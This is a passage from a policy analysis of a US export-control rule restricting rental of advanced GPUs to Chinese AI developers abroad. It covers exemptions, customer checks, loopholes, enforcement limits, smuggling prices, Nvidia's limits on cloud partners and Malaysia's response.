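The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a TikTok user or products for an online shopper. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than large AI models. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all run such systems for enormous numbers of people.

They are also among the companies most likely to use the same GPUs for something else. A cluster that recommends videos during the day can train a language model at night, and the operator may see little difference from outside. ByteDance told potential suppliers that it wanted its planned Malaysian cluster partly for research. If it now said the cluster was for recommendations, Aolani could check only by inspecting the jobs, which customers normally don't allow. Morrison Foerster also raises the question of how the exemption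 fits with the 90-day deadline for existing arrangements.

### Five countries, and American companies in them

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. This requirement is aimed at smuggling, since officials can now review a Malaysian front company's order before the servers are shipped.

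Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption does not cover the control on remote access. Oracle can import GPUs to Johor for its American customers without a licence, but Tencent's reported 100,000 chips would need one.

The remote-access rule applies to data centers everywhere outside the United States, but some press accounts confuse it with the country licence requirement. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which the rule covers data centers in the five countries. The difference matters to Moonshot, which was looking for Nvidia GPUs at European neoclouds in early November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European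 neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). A Norwegian or French provider can still buy GPUs without a country licence, but it needs a licence if they are for a cluster that Moonshot will use above the threshold.

### How a provider can check its renters

The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip exporters and data centers to check their customers thoroughly. They have to find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The Biden administration's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers never took effect, so the new requirement is the first of its kind under US law for most operators abroad.

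A customer's written statement that it isn't Chinese will not be enough if other facts suggest it is. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) had already advised in June that companies could no longer rely on customers' certifications where there were warning signs. The firm's list of things to examine includes who the end users are, how a data center divides up its computing power, and who finances a deal or acts as an intermediary.

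The known rentals show what such checks would have to catch. Searching the directors' names would not have exposed the Chinese developer's company in Kuala Lumpur, but a provider could have refused to continue until it learned who owned the offshore parent. Tracing Alibaba's rentals from Megaspeed would have meant asking about two layers of shell companies. In Datasection's case, the warning sign was the size of the rental, since few Tokyo intermediaries would themselves use ¥30.5 billion of GPU time in a year.

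Payments are probably the best evidence of who the customer really is. A customer can hide where its engineers are by connecting through a server in Singapore, but somebody has to pay a bill of tens of millions of dollars, and the payments usually lead back to a company with enough revenue to cover it.

It isn't always obvious which company should do the checking. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, mentions a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. A landlord that supplies only space and electricity may know nothing about its tenant's customers.

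Providers also have a commercial reason not to check closely who their customers are. ByteDance's subsidiary accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and a smaller neocloud that discovers its main customer is Chinese may be unable to repay its loans. The legal definition of knowledge limits how much an operator can protect itself by not checking, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the operator was aware of.

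### Renting in the United States, and splitting the work

The largest gap is that the rule doesn't cover GPUs sold within the United States. In US law, an export leaves the country, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer happens within a foreign country. A sale of GPUs to a data center in Virginia is none of these, so the owner can still rent them to ByteDance without a licence.

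The rule could make room for Chinese customers in American data centers. Stan reports that Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing power, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". If American companies move some of their work to Johor, they free GPUs at home that Chinese companies could rent. The law permits this, but large American providers would risk a political scandal by taking on many Chinese customers, and Congress would probably respond. The main American cloud providers have never said how much they rent to Chinese companies now.

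Splitting the work between many sites is also legal if the sites are not linked. With 41 eight-GPU B200 servers at each of ten independent data centers, a Chinese company would have 3,280 GPUs, or about 7,500 H100e, with no site over the threshold. It could use them to run finished models or test ideas for new ones, but it could not easily train one large model, because connecting the sites to do so would count as linking them.

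Splitting rentals across data centers could not preserve most of the rental market. Keeping a million H100e below the threshold would take about 1,300 data centers, each with only about 760 H100e for Chinese customers. The rule is therefore much more likely to stop large training runs than small-scale use.

BIS has few people to detect violations. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. At two working days per project, that officer would need almost a year to visit each one once. The officer could see which machines were present during a visit, but not who was logged in. BIS will depend on reports from exporters and providers, tips, and host governments.

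Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the US export control system, and individual foreign companies could be added to the Entity List. For a country like Malaysia, which exports a lot of electronics to the United States, an import restriction could cost more than the country earns from renting GPUs to China. The threat is therefore a strong incentive to stop evasion, though Washington might hesitate to carry it out.

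### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of a chip even if nobody exports it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the act would extend the agency's authority to foreign persons' remote access, such as over the internet, to items under US export rules. GPUs in Virginia are subject to those rules, so BIS could require a licence before their owner rented them to a company in Beijing.

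The Act would also make the November rule easier to defend in court. BIS currently has to treat a new Chinese tenant as a change in the chip's end use. An operator could challenge this, citing the agency's own 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. If Congress gave BIS explicit power over remote access, the operator would lose most of that argument.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. The rule has since made the bill less urgent for rentals abroad. The bill would still make a difference for rentals in the United States, but only if BIS used the new power, because the bill itself would not prohibit anything.

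### Will Chinese models arrive later?

Moonshot's dependence on rented GPUs is better documented than that of most Chinese laboratories. In July, it stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Cornelißen, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing K3. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia the week BIS announced the rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A new deal like this would not have had the 90-day grace period.

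Unnamed insiders expect the time between Moonshot's leading models to grow from six months to twelve or more if the company loses all its computing power abroad. K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 or later instead of around January 2027. Moonshot might keep some computing power abroad by obtaining a licence or renting in the United States, or it might offset the loss with more GPUs inside China. Still, the cancelled deal suggests that the company took the rule seriously.

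Z.ai is a less convincing example. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. By the time of Cornelißen's article, it was aiming for the end of the year, and the new restrictions might push the release into 2027. But a model planned for November should have been nearly finished when BIS announced the rule in the middle of that month. Losing access to GPUs could leave Z.ai short of machines to run the model for customers or improve it further, but would hardly explain a failure to train it. American companies' measures against distillation were also slowing both laboratories.

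For China as a whole, the share of computing power that is rented gives a rough upper limit on the delay. That share is 36% by ChinaTalk's figures, or about 27% using King's low figure. If leading training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire found, losing 36% would set Chinese developers back by about four months, and losing 27% by about two and a half. The delay would probably be shorter at first, since some of the rented chips are still only planned and BIS may license others. It could grow later, because the rule also cuts Chinese renters off from the new generations of GPUs they would have moved to.

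A delay of a few months would give officials worried about Chinese cyberattacks time to fix vulnerabilities before the next model arrives. It would matter less to officials who hope to keep China permanently behind, because they would need the restrictions to hold for years while people get better at using every workaround described above.

### Smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made substitutes

Critics of restricting rental fear that it will push Chinese companies towards smuggling, which is harder to detect and leaves the chips in China for good. Prices give this fear some support. Eight-GPU B300 servers cost up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen in late November, according to Stan. Earlier that month, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million. Downing calls the product a rack, but it was probably also an eight-GPU server,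 because a full rack of 72 GPUs would cost more than that even from a lawful seller.

Over roughly the same weeks, the hourly price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. If Chinese demand were moving from rental to smuggling, we would expect this combination of rising prices in Shenzhen and falling rental prices elsewhere.

The rule can't explain most of the black-market mark-up, however. Datasection paid about $64,000 per B300 in May, or $512,000 for eight. Before BIS announced the rule, the black-market price for eight was already $2.8 million, more than five times as much. Epoch AI found that the usual mark-up for earlier chips was 1.5 to 2 times. Arrests and closer inspections had made smuggling riskier, and Nvidia had begun limiting rentals itself. The rule may explain some of the last price increase, which was about a fifth.

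High prices also limit how far smuggling can replace rental. At $3.4 million per server, each GPU costs $425,000, enough to rent a B300 for almost seven years at the November price. Only a buyer that cannot rent or needs absolute secrecy would find that attractive. Quantity is another limit. A million rented H100e equal about 400,000 B300s, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips of all kinds in 2025. To replace what Chinese companies rent, smugglers would have to more than double their trade for a year while Malaysia and Singapore become harder to ship through.

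Huawei cannot fill the gap quickly either, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory and modern chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies that lose their rentals will certainly want more Chinese-made chips, but in the short run their orders would mostly add to Huawei's backlog. James's claim that Chinese-made chips are taking over the home market is stronger over several years, because engineers with no alternative will improve Huawei's software, and laboratories that have moved their work to Ascend chips may not return to Nvidia.

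The fastest substitute for rented GPUs would be the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in storage in Hong Kong, if they exist. Beijing could legally admit them to the mainland without any new American licence, and they would replace more than half of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is rented. Chinese officials have kept most of them out to protect domestic chipmakers. A shortage of rented GPUs would make that policy more harmful to companies like Moonshot, which may lobby to change it.

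### Leverage and intelligence

Rental gives the United States some control that it loses when a developer switches to smuggled or Chinese-made chips. A provider can close an account in a day, and American officials can ask or compel some providers to report what their customers do. On this view, the United States should want Chinese laboratories to depend on GPUs in Malaysia, as long as it could cut them off in a crisis.

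But cutting off a developer in a crisis might come too late, because it would only stop the next model. The developer can take home the weights of every model it has already trained. Officials also seem to have gained only modest intelligence from the rentals. If they had known in detail who rented what, they would hardly have needed to start listing the countries involved in summer 2026, and layers of shell companies hid many customers even from the providers.

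The licence system could keep some of both advantages. BIS reviews applications for remote access case by case, whereas it would normally refuse to let the same B200s go to China. If it licensed some clusters on condition that the operator identified every user, it would learn more than it did when rentals needed no permission, and it could withdraw the licences later. If it refused nearly all applications, Chinese companies would have no reason to stay in a system that American officials can watch. The argument about leverage therefore depends on how many licences BIS grants, and it will be hard to judge until BIS makes its first decisions after February.

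### Nvidia and the cloud providers

Nvidia began restricting rental to Chinese customers before the government did. In early November it reportedly told cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one industry reaction: "It will definitely hurt business."

Providers have to satisfy both the government's rule and Nvidia's limit, which is much looser for large providers but can be stricter for small ones. Under Nvidia's limit alone, a neocloud with 10,000 B200s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, nearly 15 times the number that now requires a licence. A provider with 500 B200s that rents 300 to a Chinese company would be below the government's threshold but would probably exceed Nvidia's limit by getting more than half of its revenue from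 China.

Nvidia may lose little revenue in the short run. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to a Taiwanese newspaper that Stan cites, so other customers are waiting for any GPUs that Chinese renters give up. The shortage also helps operators that have lost Chinese tenants, because their machines are available immediately. Even after rental prices fell in November, a B300 rented for far more than the $4.55 an hour of a year earlier.

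Some operators are in a riskier position than that average suggests. A long contract with Tencent or ByteDance let a small operator borrow money to buy GPUs. Spot rents may be higher than what Tencent was paying, but a lender cares more about income in year four than about this month's price. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled business, which suggests that many operators have yet to find replacement customers.

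### Beijing and the host countries

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible because China has limited exports of gallium and rare earths in earlier disputes, and electronics makers worldwide need both. But China has less reason to escalate over rental than over some other controls, because its own officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips and the rule also pushes those companies away from them.

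Malaysia has the most to lose of the host countries. Data centers have brought it nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data center and cloud projects brought in RM123.5 billion, roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Investors and lenders were reassessing projects that counted on Chinese demand.

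Malaysia's government decided to cooperate but asked the US to clarify what it had to do. Even before the rule, it was considering a law to let officials monitor how data centers use high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Two days after BIS announced the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, sought clarification about licences and services to third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. He promised to notify the 117 approved projects once Washington officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Within a week, Malaysia had told them to comply. It also advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve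 Megaspeed and the six other companies that the US had just blacklisted, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

A Malaysian monitoring law could help enforcement more than anything BIS can do alone, because local inspectors can demand an operator's customer records and return at any time. Singapore has been more reserved and generally does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

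The rule will also burden operators that have no Chinese customers. A Malaysian neocloud in Johor that has never had one still needs a licence for its next shipment of GPUs, while an American competitor there can import the same servers by filing a monthly report.
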